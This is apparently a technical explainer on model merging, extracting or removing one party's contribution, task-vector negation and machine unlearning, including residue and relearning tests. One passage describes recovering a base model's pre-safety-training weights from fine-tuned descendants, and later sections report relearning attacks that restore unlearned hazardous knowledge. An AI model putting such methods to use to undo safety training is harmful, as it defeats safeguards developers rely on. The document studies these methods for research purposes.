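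ReTeX therefore learns an approximate offset to add to the merged weights. In the three-weight example, plain averaging would give a merged change of (2.1, 2.55, −1.45). The offset that turns this into Ana's task vector is (1.9, −2.45, −1.55). Anyone who has both the merged model and this offset can add them to recover Ana's model.

A small network produces the offsets, and it learns them as follows:

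1. Pick one of the original models at random and look up its label, a short list of adjustable numbers.
2. For each weight matrix, turn the label into a thin matrix and multiply it by a second thin matrix that all the models share. The product is the predicted offset.
3. Add the offset to the merged weights and measure the squared difference from the original model's weights.
4. Adjust the labels and the network to reduce that difference.

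The quantity that training minimizes is the average over all parties t of

‖(θ_merged + β̂_t) − θ_t‖²,

where β̂_t is the predicted offset and θ_t is the party's original model. So the predictor was trained on the very models that it later recovers. This took about 54 minutes on one graphics card for eight tasks and used no examples of the tasks themselves. Afterwards, the originals are no longer needed, because the predictor contains a compressed version of what distinguishes each of them from the merged model.

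ReTeX's design suggests that its network stores a separate thin matrix for each party. Many of the image model's matrices are 768 by 768, and the standard setting gives each party a thin matrix with a third as many entries as one of these. Accuracy levelled off once the labels had about as many numbers as there were parties, which is enough for the network to hold a separate matrix for each. ReTeX saves storage for someone who wants to run many specialists from one file, but it cannot recover Ana's model unless someone trained a predictor before she lost it.

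Jung and colleagues also had to work out which model to recover for each input. They took 64 sample inputs from each task's training data, recorded the merged model's internal responses to them, and matched each new input to the task with the most similar responses. This identified the right task 98.9% of the time on clean images. Ana could skip this step, since she knows which model is hers.

Recovery was less complete with more parties or more similar ones. With 50 image tasks, accuracy after recovery was 81.5%, compared with 90.8% for the original models. When each of eight models specialized in a different group of bird species, accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 78.1%.

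Averages can also hide large differences between parties. On seven language tasks, the recovered models reached 97.5% of the originals' performance on average. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 48.0%, which Jung and colleagues attribute to that model's sensitivity to small errors in its weights. On Winogrande, a similar test, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 95.0%, which means the recovered model performed better than the original but was not the same model.

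### Reversible Model Merging

*Towards Reversible Model Merging for Low-Rank Weights* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) starts from a problem with merging adapters. To keep the storage savings, people may average the adapters' two thin matrices separately instead of multiplying them first. But multiplying the averaged matrices does not give the average of the adapters' products, which is also why MergeLock can spoil a merge.

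Alipour and Amiri compressed the changes that fine-tuning made to eight language models to rank 16, then merged them. The separate models averaged 83.8 on GLUE, a set of language tests, while the merged model averaged about 32.

Their alternative, Reversible Model Merging, keeps enough information to rebuild each model approximately. It treats each row of one thin matrix, and each column of the other, as a list of r numbers:

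1. Collect the corresponding list from every party's adapter.
2. Calculate the mean list and the p directions in which the parties' lists vary most.
3. For each party, store p coefficients that say how far its list lies from the mean in each direction.
4. To rebuild a party's list, start from the mean and add the directions multiplied by that party's coefficients.

For n parties, rank r and p directions, this replaces rn numbers with p(r + n) + r. With eight parties and rank 16, two directions take 64 numbers and three take 88, instead of 128.

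| What is kept | Storage | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| All eight compressed models | 100% | 83.8 |
| One merged model | 13% | 31.7–31.8 |
| Mean and two directions | 50% | 57.2 |
| Mean and three directions | 69% | 72.2 |

Some parties' models lose more performance than others. With three directions, the model for spotting paraphrases scored 86.3, slightly above its original 85.7, while a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.0 to 48.7. For models trained with adapters from the start, the average score with three directions was 58.6, compared with 77.7 for the originals.

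The method is reversible because it never fully merges the models. It keeps the equivalent of two or more models, called a basis, and rebuilds one specialist at a time when someone needs it, so Ana and Ben would never have a single model that combined their skills. It would also save no storage with only two partners. The mean and one direction could rebuild both adapters exactly, but at rank 16 this would take 34 numbers, two more than the original lists contain together.

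### Recovering a lost base model

Partners who have lost the base model cannot even calculate the total change. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, show how to recover a base model from several models fine-tuned from it. They were concerned about safety, because a developer might release only safety-trained models on the assumption that nobody can recover the original.

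Each descendant in their setting has the weights W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where W is the unknown base and Mᵢ is a low-rank adapter that someone has multiplied out and added in. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, works on each matrix separately:

1. Take the average of the descendants as a first estimate of the base.
2. Subtract this estimate from each descendant. Keep only the r strongest components of the difference as an estimate of that descendant's adapter.
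3. Subtract the estimated adapters from the descendants and average the results to get a better estimate of the base.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

It helps to begin with a low value of r and raise it gradually. The method needs no data and never runs the models.

Two descendants would not be enough, because their difference, M₁ − M₂, can be split into two low-rank parts in many ways, like the two-by-two matrix above. A third descendant removes the ambiguity in principle, because the directions in Ana's adapter appear both in the difference between her model and Ben's and in the difference between hers and Carla's. If the adapters are unrelated and their ranks are small, no other directions appear in both. More than three descendants are needed in practice because of noise and slow convergence. The error in this table is the mean squared error per weight, averaged over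 layers on a logarithmic scale.

| Base model | Descendants used | Error of a simple average | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 5 | 10⁻⁵·² | 10⁻¹⁵·⁹ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 10⁻⁷·⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷·⁸ |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 10⁻⁹·³ | 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ |
| Mistral-7B, preference training | 8 | 10⁻¹⁰·⁸ | 10⁻²²·¹ |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public sharing website, so the method doesn't depend on adapters made for the experiment. For Mistral-7B, recovery can take under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

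Recovery requires several descendants that share one base and whose changes have low rank. The adapters may have different ranks, which Horwitz and colleagues could estimate from the ranks of the differences between models. They also identified one model as a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5 because its difference from the others did not have low rank. They left recovery from fully fine-tuned models as an open problem.

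Once the base is known, subtracting it from each descendant also gives that descendant's adapter. But the descendants were never merged with one another, and having several of them provides the missing equations. If Ben trained five customer-specific adapters on top of the merged model, added each to a separate copy and then lost the original, the method might recover the merged model from the five results. Ana could then subtract her contribution using her saved task vector. Without that vector, the recovered model would be as hard to split as before.

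### Why extraction does not establish removal

All these methods use side information to extract a contribution, such as masks, a trained predictor, stored coefficients or additional models. Their tests measure how well the extracted model performs, but do not show that the contribution can be removed from the remaining model.

In a linear merge, if Ana's task vector could be extracted perfectly, Ben could subtract it to remove her contribution exactly. An approximate vector may be good enough for Ana but not for Ben. In the TALL-masks example, the extracted vector is (4.2, 0, −2.9). Subtracting it from the sum leaves (0, 5.1, 0), while Ben's own vector was (0.2, 5, 0.1). He loses his changes to the first and third weights and keeps 0.1 of Ana's change to the second. If Ana had changed a weight by 4 and Ben by 3, her extracted vector would have included the full 7, and subtracting it would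 have removed Ben's change entirely.

Deleting the side information does not remove a contribution either. If Ben deletes Ana's mask, the merged vector still contains everything she added to it. Deleting her label from a ReTeX predictor leaves him with a network that was fitted to her weights during training.

With Reversible Model Merging, deleting Ana's coefficients does not prevent her adapter from being extracted. Because the method measures every party's position from the mean, the coefficients for each direction add up to zero across the parties. If Ben's coefficient is 2 and Carla's is −5, Ana's must have been 3. Anyone with the remaining files can restore the deleted coefficients and rebuild her adapter as accurately as before.

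## Estimating a contribution and subtracting the estimate

Suppose Ana no longer has her task vector but still has her client files. Or suppose she and Ben trained a single model on pooled data, so she never had one. In either case, they can try to estimate her contribution and subtract the estimate. The simplest way is to train a model on her files, record how its weights change, and shift the shared model's weights in the opposite direction.

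### Task-vector negation

Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of subtraction in 2022, alongside the addition of task vectors, and called it negation. They fine-tuned a base model on a task they wanted it to do badly, calculated the task vector τ, and subtracted it from the base:

θ_new = θ_base − λτ.

To choose λ, they tried values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on a control task, ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over eight image tasks for CLIP ViT-L/14, the largest of the three image models they tested.

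| Model | Target task | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Base minus task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Base changed by a random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Base after reversed training | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The direction of the vector matters. Subtracting the task vector lowered accuracy on the target task by 46 points, while subtracting a random vector lowered it by only 4 for the same drop in ImageNet accuracy. Reversed training destroyed most of the model's other abilities along with its ability on the target task.

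The team also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. In both experiments, performance on the control task fell only slightly, partly because of how the team chose λ.

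Negation worked best where fine-tuning had improved the model most. On photographs of house numbers, fine-tuning raised the model's score by 39 points, and negation lowered the base model's score by 52. On photographs of scenes, fine-tuning raised the score by 14 points, and negation lowered it by about 18. If the base model already translated legal German well, fine-tuning on Ana's files would barely change that skill, and the resulting vector would contain little information about how to weaken it.

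### Subtracting a vector that was never added

Negation uses the same arithmetic as removing Ana's contribution from a merged model but starts from different weights, as the three-weight network shows.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's task vector | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Merged model (task arithmetic, λ = 1) | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Merged model minus Ana's vector | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
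| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Base model minus Ana's vector | 0.4 | 2.4 | −1.1 |

Subtracting Ana's vector from the merged model gives Ben's model, because the merge added that vector. Subtracting it from the base gives a model that nobody trained, which is as far from the base as Ana's model is, but in the opposite direction.

Negation can make a model worse than it would have been if the party had never contributed. The CLIP base model read handwritten digits with 76.4% accuracy before fine-tuning. After negation, its accuracy was 2.7%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. To score that far below chance, the model must still give answers that depend on which digit is in the picture. Negation had made it avoid the right answer, which is closer to suppressing the party's contribution than to removing it.

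The two operations overlap when someone subtracts too much. If Ben subtracted Ana's vector twice from the merged model, he would get (0.2, 2.3, −0.6), which is his own model with her vector negated. More generally, let τ̂_Ana be an estimate of her vector. In task arithmetic with λ = 1, subtracting the estimate gives

θ_merged − τ̂_Ana = θ_Ben − (τ̂_Ana − τ_Ana).

The bracketed part is the error in the estimate. The merge never added this error, so subtracting it changes Ben's model the same way negation changes a base model.

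*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) derived changes from one image model and negated them in another at increasing strengths (λ). Up to λ = 1, accuracy on the unwanted task fell steeply while accuracy on two control tasks barely changed. Beyond that, all three declined together. Near complete erasure, the last eight-point drop on the unwanted task came with a 25-point drop on the control task. Changes derived from the target model itself reached the same level of forgetting at λ = 1, with about half the loss of accuracy on the controls. If Ana has to estimate her contribution, using the model she wants to change would probably help.

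### Why the angle between task vectors matters

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular. The exceptions were tasks that needed similar skills, such as reading handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, or two tasks that used satellite images.

A simple case shows why this protects other tasks. Suppose Ben's loss is half the squared distance from his own fine-tuned model, and his and Ana's task vectors each have length 1. The base model is at distance 1 from Ben's model, so his loss there is 0.5. We then subtract half of Ana's vector from the base model.

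| Cosine of the angle between the vectors | Ben's loss before | Ben's loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.925 |
| 1 (same direction) | 0.5 | 1.125 |

For this loss, the increase is

½ · (λ²‖τ_Ana‖² + 2λ τ_Ana · τ_Ben).

When the vectors are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and only the λ² term remains, which is very small when λ is small. If the vectors overlap, subtracting Ana's vector also moves the model away from what Ben needs. With λ = 0.1, the increase is 0.005 for perpendicular vectors and 0.065 for vectors with a cosine of 0.6, or 13 times as much.

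Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, proved a more general limit on the harm. Let C be an upper limit on the squared length of every task vector, ε the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, and K a measure of how sharply Ben's loss can curve near his fine-tuned model. If λ is between 0 and 1 and each party's fine-tuning ended at a minimum of its own loss, then

loss_Ben(θ_base − λτ_Ana) − loss_Ben(θ_base) ≤ K·C·(3/2 + ε).

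The proof has two steps:

1. The squared distance from the negated model to Ben's fine-tuned model is at most 2C(1 + ε). His loss at the negated model is therefore at most KC(1 + ε) above its minimum.
2. The squared distance from the base model to Ben's is at most C, so the two losses there differ by at most KC/2. Adding this to the result of step 1 gives the bound.

The theorem's guarantee depends mostly on C being small, so it offers only limited support for the importance of right angles. The bound is 1.5KC if all the vectors are perpendicular and rises only to 2.5KC if they point the same way. Zeng and colleagues measured two versions of CLIP and found that the task vectors were only 0.3% to 0.7% as long as the base model's weight vector.

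Even so, the bound can be very loose. Zeng and colleagues suggest K = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.2 as reasonable values for a similar bound on addition. With these values, the negation bound allows Ben's loss to rise by 6.8. For comparison, a classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9. The theorem therefore cannot explain why negation hurt performance on ImageNet so little.

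It also covers only subtraction from the base model. Subtracting the exact vector that a linear merge added removes it completely, whatever the angle between Ana's and Ben's vectors, even if the two are identical. If the vector is an estimate, the result depends on the length of the error and how much the error overlaps with the changes Ben needs.

A rough estimate may be enough to weaken a skill. Zeng and colleagues compressed eight task vectors into four, rebuilt approximate versions of all eight, and subtracted those from CLIP ViT-L/14. With the best compression method for this model, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks was 17.8%, slightly lower than with the original vectors. ImageNet accuracy was 72.4%. With random compression, accuracy on the unwanted tasks was 58.9%, so the approximation has to preserve the directions that matter. But low accuracy on Ana's task doesn't mean the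 rest of the model matches the retrained reference.

### Making the estimate from a shared model

If Ana and Ben trained on pooled data, they can start from the shared model θ, train it further on Ana's files to get θ′, and subtract a multiple of the difference:

θ_new = θ − α(θ′ − θ).

The difference shows how more training on her files would change the model now, which may not be how her files changed it originally. It can also include general changes that Ben's documents would have produced.

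NegMerge (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) is meant to filter out the accidental part of such an estimate. It makes several estimates with different training settings, keeps a weight's change only if every estimate gives it the same sign, and averages the estimates for each weight it keeps. Suppose three runs change one weight by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and another by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. NegMerge subtracts a multiple of 0.4 from the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The estimates all come from the same party's data, unlike the changes compared in the TIES vote.

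Tang and colleagues compared NegMerge with plain negation on a shared image classifier and found little difference. Both methods hurt the model's performance on the remaining data. A change that helps with Ana's files in every run can still be necessary for Ben's.

### How Unmerge chooses what to subtract

Tang and colleagues' own method, Unmerge, uses the inputs to each layer to estimate which part of a model's total change to subtract. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. In basic gradient training, each step changes that matrix only along the inputs the layer has just received. If Ana's files never activate one of a layer's inputs, training on them leaves the weights attached to that input unchanged. Her contribution should therefore lie mostly along the directions in which the inputs her files produce vary.

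Let τ_m be the total change to a layer during training. The method works as follows:

1. Run Ana's and Ben's data through the finished model and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find a small set of directions that describe Ana's inputs, called the forget subspace, and another set that describe Ben's, called the retain subspace.
3. Find a change τ_F, made only of directions in the forget subspace, that minimizes the objective below.
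4. Subtract α·τ_F from the layer, where α is a chosen strength.

The objective is

‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + λ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖².

The projections P_F and P_R keep only the part of a change that lies in the forget subspace and the retain subspace, respectively. The term (τ_m − τ_F)P_F is what would remain along Ana's directions after subtraction, so making it small makes the removal more thorough. The λ term penalizes subtracting anything along Ben's directions, and the γ term penalizes large changes in general.

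For a single direction, the solution takes a few lines of algebra. Let a be the size of the total change along one of Ana's directions, b the amount to subtract, and σ the cosine of the angle between that direction and Ben's subspace. The method minimizes

(a − b)² + λσ²b² + γb².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = a / (1 + γ + λσ²).

The fraction 1/(1 + γ + λσ²) is called the gain. The same formula applies with several directions if they are chosen to align with Ben's subspace as closely as possible. This table uses γ = 0, λ = 9 and α = 1.

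| Direction | σ | Share of the change that Unmerge subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Private to Ana | 0 | 100% |
| Partly shared | 0.6 | 24% |
| Fully shared | 1 | 10% |

Unmerge removes the whole change along a direction if Ana's legal vocabulary uses that direction and Ben's freight documents never do. It removes very little of what the model learned about dates and addresses if both parties' files contain them.

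The gain depends on how the inputs overlap, not on whose training produced the change. Suppose the total change along a fully shared direction is 4. In one merge, Ana supplied 3 and Ben 1; in another, Ana supplied 1 and Ben 3. If the contributions simply add, removing Ana's exactly should leave 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Unmerge leaves 3.6 in both. It can't distinguish the two cases because the total is the same, and two unknown numbers can't be recovered from their sum.

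### Results beside retraining

The main tests used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and an image network called ResNet-50. Tang and colleagues trained the network on all the classes together and then removed a group of five, which contained 2,500 of the 50,000 training pictures. They repeated this for trees, aquatic mammals and vehicles. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for models that started from a pretrained base.

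| Method | Removed pictures | Remaining pictures | New pictures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 1 |
| Plain negation | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.858 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 0.860 |
| Unmerge, main directions of variation | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.985 |
| Unmerge, one direction per cluster | 0.1 | 99.6 | 78.3 | 0.974 |
| Unmerge, one direction per class | 0.7 | 99.2 | 76.9 | 0.950 |

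The combined score is 1 when all three accuracies match the retrained model's, and it falls as any of them moves away in either direction. The three versions of Unmerge differ in how they choose the forget subspace. One uses the directions in which the unwanted inputs vary most. The others train simple classifiers to distinguish clusters or classes of unwanted inputs from the remaining data, and use the directions those classifiers find.

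No version was best in every test. For models trained from random weights, the version with one direction per class led with 0.991, while the version using the main directions of variation fell to 0.923. An earlier method by Kodge, Saha and Roy, which also works with layer inputs, scored 0.962 in the pretrained test, so the advantage over it was much smaller than the advantage over negation.

The penalty on shared directions accounts for most of Unmerge's success. In the tree test with a pretrained base, the version using the main directions of variation scored 0.987 with the penalty and at best 0.817 without it. For the model trained from random weights, removing the penalty lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.498.

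The overlap between the two subspaces also varied with depth. It averaged 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, which respond to general features such as edges and textures, and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block of layers. The team therefore left most of the early layers unchanged, which improved accuracy on remaining and new pictures by 2 to 5 points.

The team got these results by optimization, not directly from the gain formula. They started with τ_F set to the full change along the forget directions and took 100 optimization steps towards the solution, which they did not always reach. When they retuned the settings, the exact formula did about as well or better in five of six tree tests, but scored only 0.65 in the sixth.

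The settings that worked best also subtracted more than training had added. In one version, γ was 0.5 and α was 2.5, so the method subtracted 2.5/1.5, or 167%, of the change along a private direction. Tang and colleagues suggest that the excess makes up for unwanted information outside the few directions they chose. Along the chosen directions, however, the extra 67% is a form of negation.

Removing whole classes is also a fairly easy test. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the five class labels in the original model's output would match retraining on the combined score. It would also match retraining in tests of whether someone can tell which pictures were in the training data. Similar accuracy can also hide other differences between models. In the pretrained tree test, the version with one direction per class classified only 0.12% of the removed pictures correctly, but its predicted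 probabilities for them were further from the retrained model's than those of any other method compared.

### The language-model test

Tang and colleagues also ran a small test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, using TOFU's invented authors. They removed 20 of the 200 authors and compared the result with a model trained only on the other 180. In this table, answer probability is the average normalized probability of the correct answers about the removed authors, and utility is how well the model still does on other questions.

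| Model | Answer probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 0.951 | 0.666 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 0.124 | 0.650 |
| After Unmerge | 0.200 | 0.630 |
| After RMU, another unlearning method | 0.037 | 0.633 |

In a statistical test on the models' answers about the removed authors, the Unmerge model did not differ significantly from the retrained one at the 5% level (p = 0.13). Neither did the RMU model (p = 0.09), but RMU had lowered the answer probability well below the retrained model's.

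The method needed substantial changes to reach this result. With the ordinary forget subspace, the directions for the removed and remaining authors overlapped by about 0.9, and the model forgot both groups at the same rate. The team had to take out the 1,024 strongest retain directions before choosing the forget subspace, and then multiply the estimate by 64. They describe the result as extrapolation along the authors' private directions rather than removal of what fine-tuning had added. The comparison is preliminary because it used one model and one run, and because the team tuned Unmerge with help from the retrained model but left RMU at its default settings.

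### When the leaver's data looks like everyone else's

Unmerge failed when the pictures to remove had nothing in common. Tang and colleagues chose 2,500 pictures at random from all 100 classes and tried to remove their influence from a model trained from random weights. The second column gives the average accuracy of nine attacks that use the model's outputs to distinguish the removed pictures from the remaining ones.

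| Method | Removed pictures classified correctly | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 74.9% | 68% |
| Unmerge, main directions of variation | 99.6% | 50% |
| Training on random labels | 69.8% | 87% |

The retrained model could still classify most of the removed pictures, but it had not memorized them, so it made more mistakes on them than on the pictures it was trained on. After Unmerge, the model still had almost all of the removed pictures memorized. The attacks did no better than chance because this model still responded to both groups as it would to training pictures.

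Training on the pictures to be removed with random labels brought accuracy closer to the retrained model's, but it made those pictures easier to pick out than retraining did. If they were Ana's, trying to remove them this way would have made them easier to identify as hers. No method in the comparison matched retraining, including when the request was to remove half the pictures of each tree class.

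Unmerge can give some warning of this failure before anyone changes the model. Its separability score is the share of variation in the unwanted inputs that the forget subspace captures, multiplied by one minus the average overlap with the retain subspace. For the trees, this was 0.44 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.17, and for the random pictures 0.42 × (1 − 0.83) = 0.07. The score is only useful when compared with the score of a random set from the same data, since removal worked reasonably well on another image dataset with scores between 0.07 and 0.10.

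If Ana ran a second freight company instead of a translation agency, most of her inputs would resemble Ben's. Unmerge would rightly leave the general knowledge of freight in the model, but it might also leave particular shipments and clients that the model had memorized from her files. A stronger subtraction would not solve this. In the random-picture test with a pretrained base, lowering accuracy on the removed pictures to the level of a retrained model also lowered accuracy on the remaining ones by 13 points.

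### The spread between retrained models

For pooled training, comparing an estimate's weights with those of a retrained model does not show how good the estimate is. Tang and colleagues retrained the model without the pictures of trees several times, starting from the same pretrained base but changing the order of the remaining pictures. Averaged over the layers, the difference between two retrained models' task vectors was 0.72 to 0.73 times the length of one of them, so two equally valid references were nearly three-quarters as far apart as either was from the base.

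The original model, with nothing removed, had a relative error of 0.75 from the retrained reference. The versions of Unmerge had errors between 0.750 and 0.754. A perfect removal could therefore look almost the same as no removal by this measure. For models trained from random weights, the relative error between retrainings was 1.5 to 1.7, and their changes were almost perpendicular.

The same spread between training runs matters if Ana loses her model and retrains it without the records needed for an exact rerun. If the new task vector differed from the original by 72% of the original's length, subtracting it from a linear merge would leave an error of that size, though the error might have little effect on the model's answers.

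The main experiments removed image classes rather than a principal's contribution. With the trees removed, the remaining training data had no pictures of trees, whereas Ana's and Ben's files would probably share some subjects and differ in others. A principal's files would also cover many subjects, so a few directions per layer might not describe them. The test with invented authors is a closer comparison, and in it the ordinary forget subspace was not selective enough to work.

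## What remains after a contribution has been removed

Suppose Ben has removed Ana's contribution with one of the approximate methods, and his model can still name one of her clients. Perhaps the removal was incomplete, or perhaps the client also appears in Ben's freight documents. Residue is whatever of Ana's contribution the model still holds and would not otherwise have had, so Ben has to measure it against the retrained reference. For any test that gives a score,

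residue = score after removal − score of the retrained reference.

If Ben's model names the client 50% of the time and the reference does so 20% of the time, the residue is the difference, 30 points. A negative residue means the removal also took out information Ben's model would have had anyway.

### Errors in both directions

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), can detect both errors. Its five documents describe 120 invented professors, and each document is written in a different style, such as an interview or a ranked list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 that appear in no other. A model that unlearns one document should forget those 12 but keep the 60 shared ones, because the other four documents describe them too.

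Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents, tried nine methods of removing one of them, and trained a reference model on the other four. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the models' answers match the wording of the correct answers.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five | Facts only in one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
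| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Reversed training | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

Task-vector subtraction left a residue of 30.1 points on the removed document's own facts. It also lowered the model's score by 35.9 points on shared facts that it should have kept. The vector was an estimate because the original model had learned all the documents together. None of the nine methods scored below 24.3 on the removed document's own facts or above 74.0 on the shared facts.

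The damage is partly due to the stopping rule. Each method ran until the score in the last column fell below 70, so every method had to do some harm. Stopping earlier would have preserved more facts and probably left more residue. But the rule does not explain why eight of the nine methods damaged the shared facts more than the facts in the last column. For Ana and Ben, the knowledge most at risk may be what both of them taught the model, such as how to fill in the new customs form.

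### Kinds of residue

A model can hold residue without showing it in its answers, so different kinds need different tests.

| What may remain | Test |
|---|---|
| Answers | Ask about the removed material in many different ways |
| Knowledge that returns | Train the model briefly on other text, then ask again |
| Internal features | See whether the model's internal responses still group the removed material together |
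| Signs of particular training data | Compare the model's response to the removed files with its response to similar files it never saw |
| Signs of a removal | Look for behaviour that a model without the material would not show |

All of these tests need the retrained reference as a control, or a good substitute for it. Several prominent studies have neither.

Asking questions is the simplest test, but asking each one only once can miss a lot of what the model still knows. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) put each question in 15 wordings, with and without unrelated questions and answers in front of it. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. This raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43%. But no list of questions is complete, and a wrong answer may mean only that the model has learned not to give the right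 one.

### Knowledge that returns after harmless training

If a removal method has only suppressed an answer, further training can bring it back, even if the training text does not contain the answer. This could easily happen to Ben, who will probably keep training his model.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR that includes a test for this. In one case, they made a language model unlearn the Harry Potter books and then trained it on one of three texts: a description of the main character, general material about wizards and magic, or "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. None of the texts contained the answers to the test questions. For models that unlearned the books through reversed training, the table shows how much the answers overlapped with the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

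| Removed material | After removal | After closely related text | After loosely related text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that every text brings some knowledge back and that related text brings back more. The filler does not quite fit this conclusion, because it lowered the scores on famous people for all three removal methods. The comparison also lacks a retrained model that received the same extra training. A description of Harry Potter might improve any model's answers about the books by teaching it something about them.

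Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, doubt that a text's topic matters most. The texts in BLUR differed in length, so some models received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every text and recorded the best score during training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared.

They then ran their own experiment with TOFU's invented authors. They made a Llama model with 7 billion weights forget 10 of the 200 authors, trained it on one of two sets of questions and answers, and asked for the forgotten authors' full names. One set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of reversed training, the first set restored no names, even though such questions can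 contain the names themselves. The second restored names within a few steps. The model could not have learned these invented names from questions about other people, so they must have been residue.

The removal mostly suppressed the wording the answers shared ("The full name of the author is...") and affected the names less. When further training restored that wording, the names came back too. Rewording the questions in many ways before the removal largely prevented this. Ben might therefore need to be most careful with new documents laid out like Ana's, even if they concern different clients.

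### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded an 8-billion-weight Llama model's internal responses to the material they wanted to remove, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation in those responses, while many minor directions accounted for the rest. Existing removal methods mainly changed the responses along the dominant directions, and further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes.

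Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, predicts that the share of a change that further training reverses is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, training reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses only 3%.

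The team evaluated a method aimed at the minor components by removing a set of facts, retraining the model on 80% of them, and testing it on the other 20%. They split the facts so that one group revealed little about the other. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about computer security, on which the original model scored 57.6% and guessing would score about 25%.

| Removal method | After removal | After further training |
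|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Aimed at minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both changes | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Almost everything came back after the basic method. Targeting the minor components alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from the filter, an earlier technique. But the filter also works by removing dominant components from the updates, so its success is consistent with the explanation. The combined method barely affected the model's general knowledge.

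### Removal that lasted

Singh and colleagues provide the best evidence that removed knowledge need not return. Their method trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the removed facts while keeping its original responses to other questions. Its loss function makes the first updates small, so the removal training can run for a long time without much damage to the rest of the model.

The team removed 100 facts about five lesser-known historical topics from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Before removal, the model answered 76% of the questions correctly in at least one wording. The next table shows the results after 400 removal steps, using the same strict measure. The last column covers related facts that the model was supposed to keep.

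| Method | After removal | After training on unrelated data | After training on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' method | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Method with a more common error measure | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| Reversed training plus training on facts to keep | 1% | 48% | 53% |

Shortening the removal from 400 steps to 200 raised accuracy under the new method to 23% after training on related facts. In a harder test, the team trained the model on the removed facts about two of the topics and asked about the other three. Accuracy was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Storing the weights with fewer digits did not bring back the removed knowledge, although it had done so after some other removal methods.

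These results rule out the claim that unlearned knowledge always comes back quickly. They cover models of up to 8 billion weights and short questions in English, and a different text or longer training might still recover more. The facts came from the model's original training, so there was no model retrained without them for comparison. Some of the remaining few percent could be lucky guesses that such a model would also make.

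A retrained control is especially important when the further training uses the removed material itself, since any model can learn that. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) included one in *The Unseen Threat*. They removed half the pictures in one class of CIFAR-10 and counted how many passes through those pictures each model needed to learn them. The retrained model needed about 17. The NegGrad+ method needed only one, although its results on the usual accuracy and privacy tests were among the closest to the retrained model's. Two other methods needed more than 30, which suggests they had made the pictures harder to learn than if the model had never seen them.

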